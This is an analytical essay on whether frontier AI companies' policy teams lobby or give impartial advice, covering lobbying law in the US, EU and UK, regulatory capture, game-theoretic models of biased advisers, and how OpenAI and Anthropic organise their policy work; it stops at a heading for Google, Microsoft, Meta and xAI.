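# Policy teams at frontier AI companies: lobbying or impartial advice?

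## What policy teams do, and what counts as lobbying

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each employs people who deal with governments or write policy proposals and research. Their departments have different names (public policy, global affairs, governance), and "policy team" here refers to all of them. Much of their advice concerns rules that would apply to their employers.

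Officials have good reason to want that advice. The people who build a model know how it behaved in tests before release and what it would cost to repeat those tests every month, and outsiders can seldom find this out. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, note that regulators rely heavily on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to dominant technology companies, which are not disinterested. These companies sell the models being regulated, and a rule can raise their costs or keep a competitor out. How could an outsider tell how far their advice serves public safety and how far it serves the business?

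Lobbying and impartial advice are hard to tell apart, partly because they can coincide. A company may favour compulsory safety testing because it fears an accident, and also because it already owns the kind of laboratory that its rivals would have to build. Its policy team would write the same memo for either reason.

The work is also mixed. Policy teams handle government relations, meeting officials and preparing executives for hearings such as the one in May 2023 at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. They also do policy research. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper on safety standards for advanced models by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Policy teams may help to draft the company's safety framework, a published document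 that sets out which model capabilities the company considers dangerous and how it will respond to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, is an early example. They may also handle communications, which are aimed at the public as much as the government, such as Mark Zuckerberg's open letter of July 2024 defending Meta's practice of releasing its models for anyone to download. Finally, the work can include funding outside groups. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropic donors, announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent research on AI safety.

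### Where the law draws the line

In ordinary speech, lobbying means contacting officials to influence a public decision. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 uses a narrower definition because it is meant to determine who must register and file reports.

The Act's definition of lobbying, set out in the U.S. Code, starts with the "lobbying contact", a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official on behalf of a client. The communication must be about federal legislation, a regulation or executive order, the running of a federal programme (contracts included), or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. A company whose own employees lobby for it counts as its own client. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and the White House offices, the heads of departments and other senior appointees, and generals and admirals. They do not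 include state legislators, so the Act does not cover a company's campaign over a state AI bill.

A "lobbyist" under the Act is a paid person who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20 per cent of their working time for that client, over any three months, on lobbying activities. These activities include the contacts themselves, planning, and any research or background work that the person doing it intends, at the time, for use in contacts. For a full-time employee, 20 per cent is one day a week. A policy researcher who joins two meetings with Senate staff but spends less than a day a week on such meetings and preparation for them is therefore not a lobbyist.

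The last test is spending. For organisations that lobby through their own staff, the statute sets a base threshold of $10,000 a quarter, adjusted for inflation every four years. Since January 2025, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), such an organisation need not register if its lobbying expenses are at or below $16,000 in the quarter. For outside lobbying firms, the threshold is $3,500 of income from a given client. The guidance, which does not have the force of law, also gives an example. An employee spends a quarter of her time on a legislative issue and contacts a congressman about it once, in June, with no plan to do so again. Her company need not register. In August her supervisor tells her to follow up. The second contact makes her a lobbyist, and the company then has 45 days to register.

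The previous law, passed in 1946, was looser. According to a U.S. House of Representatives report on the 1995 reform, officials had read it to cover only people who spent most of their time in direct contact with members of Congress. In 1991 government auditors checked a directory of some 13,500 Washington representatives and found that almost 10,000 of those listed were not registered.

The exemptions matter most for AI policy because so much company advice takes exempt forms. Testimony to a congressional committee is not a lobbying contact, nor is a written statement for the record of a hearing. Comments filed in a public proceeding are also exempt, as are replies to notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, where agencies publish requests for information (public calls for written comments on a policy question). So are speeches, articles and other published material,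 and written answers to an official who has asked for specific information. None of the five examples above would be a lobbying contact in itself, because Altman was testifying, three of the others were publications, and a research grant is not a communication to an official. An employee of the same companies who made the same proposals to a senator's aide in private would be making a lobbying contact.

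Under the House guidance, an exempt communication still counts as a lobbying activity when it supports other communications that are lobbying contacts. The hours a team spends on a public comment may therefore count towards the 20 per cent if the team also intends to use the comment in meetings. Whether they count depends on what the staff intended when writing it, which an outsider can rarely establish.

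The EU draws the line by purpose. Under the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), which governs the Transparency Register of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, any activity carried out with the objective of influencing EU policy, legislation or decision-making is covered unless an exemption applies. The definition contains no minimum of time or money. Each institution then decides which of the covered activities it will open only to registered organisations. The difference shows in everyday tasks:

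| Task of a company's own staff | Lobbying contact under the US Act? | Covered activity in the EU, if meant to influence policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a legislator about a bill | Yes | Yes |
| Speaking at a legislative hearing | No | Yes |
| Answering a public consultation | No | Yes |
| Publishing a position paper | No | Yes |
| Doing research for use in meetings | No, but it counts as lobbying activity | Yes |
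| Answering in writing an official's specific request for facts | No | No |

In the United Kingdom, none of these tasks would require the company to join the statutory register. *Guidance from the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists* (2025) limits the duty to register to people and firms who lobby on behalf of a paying client, which excludes those who lobby for their employer. Even for consultants, the duty covers only communications made personally to ministers, permanent secretaries (the civil servants who head departments) and a few officials of equal rank, so a message to a minister's special adviser does not count.

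This may change. In July 2026, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the British government's ethics watchdog, called for a much wider register, as Civil Service World reported in *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). According to Wingate's *‘Wholly inadequate’ lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says*, the commission had heard that the present register covers 4 to 6 per cent of lobbying, and it named "big tech" among the sectors that do much of their most significant lobbying for government contracts in-house. British departments do publish lists of the meetings that ministers and senior civil servants hold with outside organisations, but the lists omit messages, and the commission found them hard to locate and sometimes impossible to reconcile with the register.

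Answering a consultation counts as lobbying in Brussels but not in Washington, and in London a company's policy officer can meet a minister without appearing in the lobbying register. The absence of a filing is therefore weak evidence that a company has stayed out of a decision.

### Influence and capture

A register can at best show who tried to influence a decision. Critics of the companies usually have a more serious charge in mind, regulatory capture, a term with several meanings in AI debates. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers.

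Capture requires both industry influence and harm to the public. If companies persuade a legislature to require accident reports, and the reports make the public safer, that is influence but not capture. A harmful law that a legislature writes without industry's help is a mistake rather than capture, even if some firm profits from it. Wei and colleagues go further and call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack.

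Capture can produce harmful rules that are too strict or too weak. Many commentators on AI consider only the economist George Stigler's 1971 model, in which established firms welcome strict rules, such as licences, because newcomers find them costlier to meet. A rule that protects incumbents in this way is a regulatory moat. Wei and colleagues follow the later academic literature in also counting weak or missing rules as possible capture. Their examples include enforcement that makes exceptions for particular companies, underfunded agencies, and preemption, where a poor national law stops the states from making or enforcing their own laws.

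*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades, though it grants that large firms have often turned existing regulation to their advantage. It adds that schools, lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, whose business AI threatens, might press a regulator just as hard. If the claim about moats is right, it weakens the suspicion that AI companies ask for strict rules to shut out rivals, but not the suspicion that they ask for lenient ones.

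Either half of the test can be hard to satisfy. People disagree about the public interest in AI, where safety, fairness and innovation may conflict, and Wei and colleagues decline to say which outcomes would count as capture. Causation is also hard to show. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture, because officials may have reached the same view on their own. Accusing others of capture can also be a lobbying tactic. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusers, particularly companies that stand to gain if a proposed rule is discredited.

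They also list fifteen means of influence. Lobbying in the legal sense falls under only one, advocacy. Others include setting the terms in which officials discuss a problem, releasing technical information selectively, and steering academic research through funding. A company could use any of these three without making a lobbying contact.

### Partial advice and true advice

Capture describes what became of a policy, so judging a single piece of advice, perhaps years before the outcome is known, requires other terms. The usual ones come from *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choices available to a decision-maker, often to one preferred option. An honest broker tries to clarify or expand them. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which tells people what they could do and leaves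 the choice to them.

Pielke's usual example is a visitor who asks the locals where to eat. In American Scientist's summary, the honest broker provides information on all the restaurants, while the issue advocate steers the visitor towards a favourite. In a talk reported by The Working Waterfront, the favourite was McDonald's, and Pielke wondered whether the person recommending it owned stock in the company or had a nephew working there. Suppose the local says that the McDonald's is cheap, close and open late. All of this may be true, whether or not the local has a stake in the restaurant, but the visitor has still learned nothing about the lobster restaurant on the harbour. Checking each statement would not expose that omission.

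Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy and criticizes only the "stealth issue advocate", who hides a preference behind a show of neutral science. He also thinks that it is very hard for one person to be an honest broker on a contested subject, that committees do it better, and that nobody needs to do it when advocates already cover the range of options. A policy team employed by one company is badly placed to be an honest broker. Its advice may still be valuable, as long as officials know whose it is and also hear from people with other interests.

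One can therefore ask whether a company's advice is accurate, whether it is complete, and whether the company would have given it if its interests had been the opposite.

A developer might tell a ministry that its tests catch most dangerous behaviour before release, and that the law should make such tests compulsory. Outside experts can check whether the claim is accurate if they have access to the model and can rerun the tests. Completeness is harder to judge, because the ministry must find out what it has not been told, such as failures the tests missed or the case for making developers pay for the harm their models cause. To judge the role of self-interest, the ministry would want to know whether the company would say the same if its rivals had a testing laboratory and it did not. Nobody can observe that directly. The closest evidence comes from advice that goes against the company's interests,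 positions that shift when its business does, and comparisons between what it says in public and what it asks for in private. If the company would not say the same, its advice may still be right, but its support for that advice is not evidence beyond the reasons it gives.

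## Theory: when can an interested adviser be believed?

The standard economic model of advice from someone with a stake in the outcome comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, an adviser knows facts that an official does not. The adviser sends a message, and the official then makes a decision that affects them both. Sending the message does not itself help or hurt either of them, nobody can check it, and the official cannot promise in advance how to respond. Game theorists call this cheap talk. Each side knows how the other's interests differ from its own and anticipates how the other will behave.

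### A worked example

Suppose an official must set the strictness of an AI safety rule on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest possible). The warranted strictness depends on facts about the technology. The adviser, an AI company, knows the warranted value, but the official considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The official's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen strictness and the warranted one, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. The company's loss works the same way, except that its target is 0.1 lower. If the warranted strictness is 0.5, the company wants 0.4.

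Both sides want a stricter rule when the danger is greater, but the official still cannot rely on exact figures from the company. If the official believed them, the company would report 0.4 whenever the truth was 0.5. If the official foresaw this and added 0.1 to each report, the company would report 0.3 instead. Whatever correction the official makes, the company has a reason to lower its figure further.

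The company can still be believed if it is vague. It can credibly say "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", but nothing more precise. An official who hears "below 0.7" picks the middle of that range, 0.35, and one who hears "above 0.7" picks 0.85. Given those responses, the company has no reason to lie. If the facts warrant exactly 0.7, the company wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both rules, so it is indifferent between them. If the facts warrant 0.65, it wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it truthfully says "below". If they warrant 0.75, it wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it truthfully says "above".

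A dividing line at 0.5 would not work. The official would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and a company that knew the truth was 0.55 would want 0.45. Because 0.45 is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, the company would lie and say the truth was below 0.5.

Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), notes for a course at MIT, gives the general condition that, at the dividing line, the adviser's target must lie midway between the two rules the official might choose. If *b* is the adviser's bias (negative if it wants laxer rules) and *c* is the dividing line, the condition is *c* + *b* = ½[*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which simplifies to *c* = ½ − 2*b*. A bias of −0.1 puts the dividing line at 0.7. An adviser with a smaller bias can be more precise, credibly distinguishing three ranges if the size of its bias is below one-twelfth and seven if it is 0.01.

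If the company instead wants a rule 0.1 stricter than the facts warrant, perhaps because strict rules hurt its rivals more, the dividing line falls at 0.3. The official chooses 0.15 after "below 0.3" and 0.65 after "above 0.3". A warning of danger is now the vaguer message, because it covers 70 per cent of the scale. With a bias of 0.25 or more in either direction, the dividing line reaches the end of the scale and the company can convey nothing, so the official ignores it and chooses 0.5.

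| What the company wants | Rule after a reassurance | Rule after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 laxer than warranted | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 stricter than warranted | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 or more away from warranted, either way | 0.50 | 0.50 |

How much an official can learn from an AI company's warning depends on whether the company gains or loses from strict rules. Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about which applies. David Sacks, who as White House adviser on AI accused the company in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear, would say it gains. Its defenders would answer that strict rules cost it money and delay its products.

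An official can learn something from the company without settling that dispute. Suppose the official thinks the company is equally likely to want lax rules or strict ones, while the company knows which it wants. If the company can again send only two messages, a warning or a reassurance, it will warn when the truth is above 0.6 if it wants lax rules, or above 0.4 if it wants strict ones. The official cannot tell which kind of company is speaking, and so chooses 0.74 after a warning and 0.26 after a reassurance.

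Mistrust hurts the company as well. When its bias is 0.1, the two vague messages reduce the official's average loss from 0.083 without advice to 0.031, and the company's from 0.093 to 0.041. The company's loss would be only 0.010 if it could bind itself in advance to tell the exact truth. Even a selfish company may therefore want outsiders to check its statements, so its support for audits is only weak evidence of public spirit.

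The same arithmetic offers a limited argument for self-regulation. If the official let the company write the rule, the rule would always be 0.1 too lax and the official's loss would be 0.010, less than the 0.031 that comes from listening to vague advice. But this holds only when the bias is small. Above about 0.29, the company's rule is worse than one the official sets without any advice. Officials also have no way to measure a company's bias.

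Real policy also has more than one dimension, which can make an interested adviser more credible. Wolitzky describes an example by the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer has no reason to believe the seller's praise for both, but can believe the seller about which is better, and that comparison raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. In the same way, a company that would like fewer rules of every kind might still give honest advice on whether accident reports or tests before release would prevent more harm, provided it was commercially indifferent between them. Wolitzky doubts that such honesty is robust, because even a slight preference for one option could determine what the adviser says.

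### Claims that an official can check

Companies can also offer evidence, for example by handing over their test logs or letting a government laboratory repeat the tests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theoretical work assumes either cheap talk or an adviser who can withhold information but cannot lie. The second assumption leads to a very different result.

Suppose the company that wants lax rules holds test results that prove exactly how strict a rule the facts warrant, and the official knows it has them. If the results warrant a strictness of only 0.1, the company publishes them, because otherwise the official will assume something closer to the average. Once companies with the best results have published, the official assumes worse of those that stay silent, so a company at 0.2 publishes too, then one at 0.3, and so on up the scale. In the end the official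 assumes that any silent company has the worst results, and every company publishes. This works even for a company whose bias is 0.4, whose cheap talk would convey nothing.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that an official may get all the relevant information from a single interested party, provided that the official reasons strategically, is well informed about the relevant variables and knows what the party wants.

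Those conditions are hard to meet in AI policy. An official who does not know which tests a company has run cannot tell a hidden result from a test that never took place. The official must also know which way the company leans, so the dispute over motives matters here too. Silence suggests alarming results if the company wants lax rules, but reassuring ones if it wants strict rules. An official who accepts favourable results without asking what is missing may be misled by statements that are all true, like Pielke's visitor who hears only about McDonald's.

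Sometimes an official lacks information because the adviser never gathered it. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the adviser must pay to learn the facts, as a lobbyist does when studying a regulation. The adviser then passes on everything it learns, because it has no reason to pay for details that the official would not believe. This result fits a policy team deciding which economic study to commission better than it fits engineers, who learn how an AI model behaves while building it. An official dealing with the policy team might do better to ask which questions the team chose not to study than to look for concealed answers.

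### Advisers with opposing interests

An official could also consult a second adviser. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan analysed a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn, neither of whom can prove what they say. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two lean in opposite directions, and never helps if they lean the same way. Even with opposing experts, the decision-maker cannot learn the whole truth from one round of advice, but may do so from a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other.

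If five frontier developers all want a lighter rule, a policymaker may thus learn little more from their five letters than from one. The result assumes that the experts know the same facts. In practice each developer knows most about its own models, so the extra letters may add some information. A campaign group that wants stricter rules has an opposing interest but usually has no access to the models. The most useful opponent would have both the knowledge and an opposing interest, and might be a rival developer with a different business or an outside laboratory with access.

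Wolitzky sketches another way to use two advisers. The official asks both for the facts and, if their answers differ, chooses a rule that both would hate. Each adviser then does best by telling the truth if it expects the other to. Few officials could make such a threat believable, and Wolitzky says that the simplest version is not necessarily realistic. The scheme would also fail if the advisers agreed on a story beforehand. When companies settle on a joint position through a trade association, which they fund to lobby for them, they remove disagreements that an official could have learned from, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone.

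Competition between advisers works better when the official can check the evidence. Milgrom and Roberts found that an official needs less prior knowledge and less strategic skill if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side has a reason to provide evidence the other left out. In many other settings, the official needs both competing advisers and sophisticated scepticism.

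Adding advisers can even do harm. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) starts from the idea that people who disagree each expect new evidence, on average, to move the other towards their own view. If disclosing evidence is expensive, a company that expects others to inform the official has less reason to pay to do so itself. Everyone may hold back, and the official may end up worse off than with fewer advisers. If hiding or falsifying evidence costs money, adding advisers can help instead, because a company has less reason to pay to hide something when others may reveal enough to persuade the official anyway. The usefulness of consulting many advisers may thus depend on whether the law makes disclosure or concealment expensive.

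### Lobbying as free staff work

All these models assume that the adviser wants to change the official's mind. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued that most direct lobbying is instead meant to help legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, by supplying policy analysis, political intelligence and labour that their offices would otherwise have to provide.

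Hall and Deardorff begin with facts that other theories explain badly. Donors give most to legislators already on their side, and the typical contribution from a political action committee, which collects money for campaigns, was well under $1,000. If lobbying were an exchange of money for votes, donors should concentrate on undecided legislators and pay substantial sums. One study they discuss estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by increasing their contributions by only $180. Legislators also give plenty of access to research groups that have no campaign money to offer.

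Persuasion does not explain lobbying much better. If lobbyists mainly sought to change minds, they should spend most of their time on undecided legislators, but studies find that they concentrate on allies. Legislators deciding how to vote can already consult colleagues, committee reports, party leaders and constituents, so a lobbyist's detailed report adds little. The same report is very useful to someone writing an amendment.

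Hall and Deardorff's own explanation is based on a shortage of time. To influence a bill, a legislator must draft text, find co-sponsors and negotiate compromises, but the legislator cares about many issues and the office has limited hours. When a lobbyist does some of the work on one issue, progress on it takes less of the office's time, and the legislator pursues it further. In economic terms, lobbying changes the legislator's budget but not the legislator's preferences.

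Serlin and You (2026), writing about trade policy, likewise find that the exchange theory is hard to reconcile with a large body of evidence on how lobbying works, and they present the subsidy theory as an alternative. Hall and Deardorff do not rule out exchange or persuasion, but they think the conditions for lobbying aimed at changing preferences are relatively uncommon. Those conditions may be more common in AI policy, where the subject is new and many legislators have not yet formed a view. Researchers have measured the financial returns to lobbying in other industries, but a high return does not show which mechanism produced it.

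If the subsidy theory is right, company advice cannot be judged by its honesty alone. For example, one senator might want compulsory testing of AI models while another, with an equally small staff, wants developers to pay for the harm their models cause. A company that prefers testing sends the first senator draft clauses, cost estimates and answers to likely objections. Everything it sends is accurate, but it sends the second senator nothing. The testing bill advances faster, although the company has deceived nobody and changed nobody's mind. Officials can discount a biased statement, but that does not make up for the help the second senator did not get.

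### Industries that ask for regulation

Whether an AI company gains from strict rules depends on the industry and the rule. The best-known argument that companies often gain is George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. As *Law Proofing the Future* quotes it, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler argued that an industry gets regulation from politicians in exchange for votes and money. The benefits may include subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products or fixed prices. His examples included American air travel, where the federal board that regulated airlines had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

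Industries can win rules that benefit them because the gains go to a few firms and the costs are spread over many people. A rule that brings ten firms $100 million each is worth a large lobbying effort to them. If it costs 200 million consumers $5 each, they lose as much in total as the firms gain, but hardly any of them will write a letter about it. Stigler acknowledged that some regulation burdens the industry it covers. His theory gives reason to suspect a company that asks for rules, but the suspicion still has to be tested against the particular rule.

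Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in federal regulatory agencies, added an account of how such rules win public support. In a 1983 article he described laws in parts of the American South that banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors on Sundays. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the law, and the bootleggers could offer them money.

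The Baptists in this story can be sincere and right about drink. The bootleggers matter because they may influence the details of the law. In 1977, American environmental groups and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal both supported requirements that led new power stations to install smoke-cleaning equipment. Stations that burned cleaner western coal had to install it too, so the eastern producers lost less business. The public got cleaner air, but at a higher cost than necessary.

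Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, applied Yandle's terms to AI in 2023. He cast people who sincerely fear the technology as the Baptists and company executives who would profit from barriers to competition as the bootleggers. His own firm invests in AI start-ups, which such barriers could hurt. The comparison also fits AI less well than alcohol, because one AI developer may employ both groups and have a single policy team speak for them.

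Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center and other institutes, doubts that the bootlegger account fits the technology industry. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that firms can capture a regulator without corruption, through regular dealings with officials. But he claims that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulations that would shield them from competitors, and cites Lina Khan's study of how Amazon grew while avoiding trouble under antitrust law.

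This is useful evidence that not every large company wants a licensing regime, but one company's history cannot show how an industry lobbies. At least one other case may point the other way. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg proposed to Congress that online platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they had systems for finding and removing unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems. Critics said that smaller platforms would struggle to build them, although Zuckerberg suggested that the requirements could vary with a platform's size.

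Frontier developers may also differ from the companies Ball had in mind. Amazon and Facebook grew with few rules specific to their products, and their size protected them from newcomers. An AI developer whose lead over cheaper competitors lasts only months might value legal barriers to entry more than they did. It might also fear any rule that slows it down while competitors abroad carry on. Its bias can therefore change direction from one rule to the next. For example, it could gain from an expensive testing requirement but lose from a law that made it pay for accidents.

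### Predictions that an outsider can test

The theories predict some differences in behaviour that outsiders can observe.

A company's policy positions are most informative when they would cost it more than they would cost its competitors. A high cost alone shows little, because rules that keep competitors out are also expensive for the firms they protect. A company's position on exemptions for small firms is therefore useful evidence. A developer that wants to keep competitors out should oppose these exemptions, while one that mainly fears accidents should accept them for firms whose models pose little danger. A developer that mainly fears accidents should also support some rules that fall mainly on itself, such as a duty to report its own failures or to pay for the damage they cause. Such support is weaker evidence when a bill has no chance of passing, because the company will never have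 to bear the expense of complying and may win goodwill from customers and recruits.

Disagreements between rivals also offer evidence about their motives. If companies follow their commercial interests, their positions should match their businesses and change when those businesses change. A company that lets anyone download its models should oppose restrictions on doing so, while a company that sells access to its models has less to lose from them. If evidence of danger is the main influence, companies that have seen similar test results should move toward similar positions, even when they earn their money differently. This comparison can mislead when beliefs shaped the business. People who fear misuse may found a company that keeps its models closed, and its advice will then match its business because both came from that fear.

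A company's public and private positions can be compared where records of both exist. A company that praises regulation in public while asking officials to weaken it is using its public statements as cheap talk. Private requests may be more detailed than public ones for innocent reasons, such as protecting a trade secret or correcting an unworkable clause, so the comparison should focus on whom the requests would benefit. If they would nearly always ease the rule for the company or tighten it for its rivals, commercial interest is the more likely explanation.

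Under the subsidy theory, a company might take the same position everywhere but give its help selectively. Testing for this would mean examining which offices received its draft text and how much of that text appeared in the bill.

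## How the companies organise their policy work

A company's policy advice comes from researchers, lawyers, lobbyists and former officials, though the economic models treat the company as one adviser with one bias. The pressure on each of these people depends partly on who supervises them. A researcher who reports to the head of lobbying, for example, may hesitate to publish a result that would help the company's opponents in a dispute over a bill.

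### OpenAI

OpenAI's early policy staff were largely researchers. Miles Brundage spent more than six years there, first as a research scientist on the Policy team, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior adviser for "AGI readiness". This meant how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage credits his teams with starting the programme in which outsiders probe OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour, and with driving its first system cards, the reports that accompany new models. His teams also published research on AI regulation and on controls over computing hardware. Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on where they were unprepared.

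He left in October 2024, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish (Fortune, 2024), and OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team. The team's economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. The other staff joined various teams, and some of their projects went to a new group called Mission Alignment. Much of the work may have continued, but no longer under a single leader.

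The government relations side was growing by then. Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official and Meta executive, had led it during Altman's 2023 appearances before legislators. Chris Lehane, who had worked in the Clinton White House and run policy at Airbnb, joined in early 2024 as vice president of public works. By August he had replaced Makanju, according to Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. Reuters' *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024) described him as a member of the executive team. He is now chief global affairs officer.

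Lehane also ran communications for most of 2026, because the previous head had left in January. Jill Hazelbaker, Uber's president, is due to take over communications in December and will report to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*). She will also oversee OpenAI's reputation, brand and partnerships (Constantin, 2026, *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*).

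Lehane's team produces political argument as well as policy proposals. In a November 2026 memo, he set out five tests on AI for the 2028 presidential election. He warned that a moratorium on data centres could become the equivalent of the 2002 vote for the Iraq war, according to *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI needs data centres, so his advice fits its commercial interests. Because the memo takes a side openly, it is ordinary issue advocacy in Pielke's sense rather than stealth issue advocacy.

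In July 2026 OpenAI added a policy team outside Lehane's department. It is headed by Dean Ball, whose 2025 paper, written before he joined OpenAI, doubted that technology firms seek regulatory moats. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that Ball had been a senior adviser at the White House science office and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball announced in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional (*That Untravell'd World*), that the team, Strategic Futures, reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. It covers catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves, effects on jobs, and relations between AI developers and government. The team will propose legislation and advise on OpenAI's internal governance. It will work closely with technical staff, lawyers and Global Affairs, so Ball can draw on engineers' knowledge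 but will also hear what the lobbyists want.

Global Affairs hired three people for state policy in September 2026 (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*). Jessica Schumer, who covers the Northeast, came from Amazon's policy team in New York and had earlier been chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who covers the Southeast, came from Meta and had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House. Thomas MacLellan, who handles state policy on cyber defence, had worked for security companies and the National Governors Association. They will help carry out what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", a plan to get large states to pass similar laws. The federal lobbying Act will not cover most of their meetings.

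Other senior appointees combine policy work with winning business. In December 2025 OpenAI chose George Osborne, a former British chancellor, to head OpenAI for Countries, which works with governments on AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). In November 2026 it appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, as senior counsellor for national security modernisation. OpenAI said he would advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security and explain to its own teams what security institutions need. Vipers, in *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role*, linked the appointment to OpenAI's efforts to win government contracts and shape policy on military AI. An official who meets Osborne or Driscoll may therefore receive both policy advice and a sales pitch.

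### Anthropic

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026 (Ekpotu, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*), giving research and advocacy separate heads. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. He was previously OpenAI's policy director, according to his ITU biography, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*.

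The Institute began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. They came from three existing groups. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effects on jobs. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the Institute would use information available only to developers and report candidly on what it learned. The Institute also planned to work on forecasting AI progress and to study how AI will interact with the legal system.

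In the same announcement, Anthropic put Sarah Heck, who had worked at the payments company Stripe and on the White House National Security Council, in charge of an expanded Public Policy team. The team works on subjects where the company already has "defined priorities and perspectives", including model transparency, export controls and infrastructure investment. On paper, Heck's staff argue for positions that Anthropic has adopted, while Clark's staff investigate questions it has not settled. In Pielke's terms, Heck's team is an issue advocate and Clark's aspires to be an honest broker. However, the Institute remains part of the company, and according to the announcement its findings will inform how Anthropic acts.

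In August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, responsible for relations with the US and other governments. He reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. The accounts of his appointment do not make clear whether Heck and Clark both report to him. If they did, the separation made in March would mean less.

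Anthropic also hired an outside firm in January 2026, according to O'Dwyer's *Avenue Solutions Takes on Claude's Developer* (2026). The founding partners of the firm, Avenue Solutions in Washington, had worked for Democratic senators. Anthropic's former general counsel now coordinates with foreign governments, according to Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel*. Teresa Carlson, who spent about two decades running government business at Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, leads Anthropic's public sector strategy. Her job mixes advice with sales, as Driscoll's and Osborne's do.

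Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* that in October 2026 Anthropic was recruiting for a "presidential engagement" programme to brief serious candidates of both parties before the 2028 election. Like Lehane's memo, the programme is meant to reach politicians before they take office. Under US law, a briefing for a candidate who holds no federal post is not a lobbying contact, even if the candidate later signs the bill discussed in the briefing.

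### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

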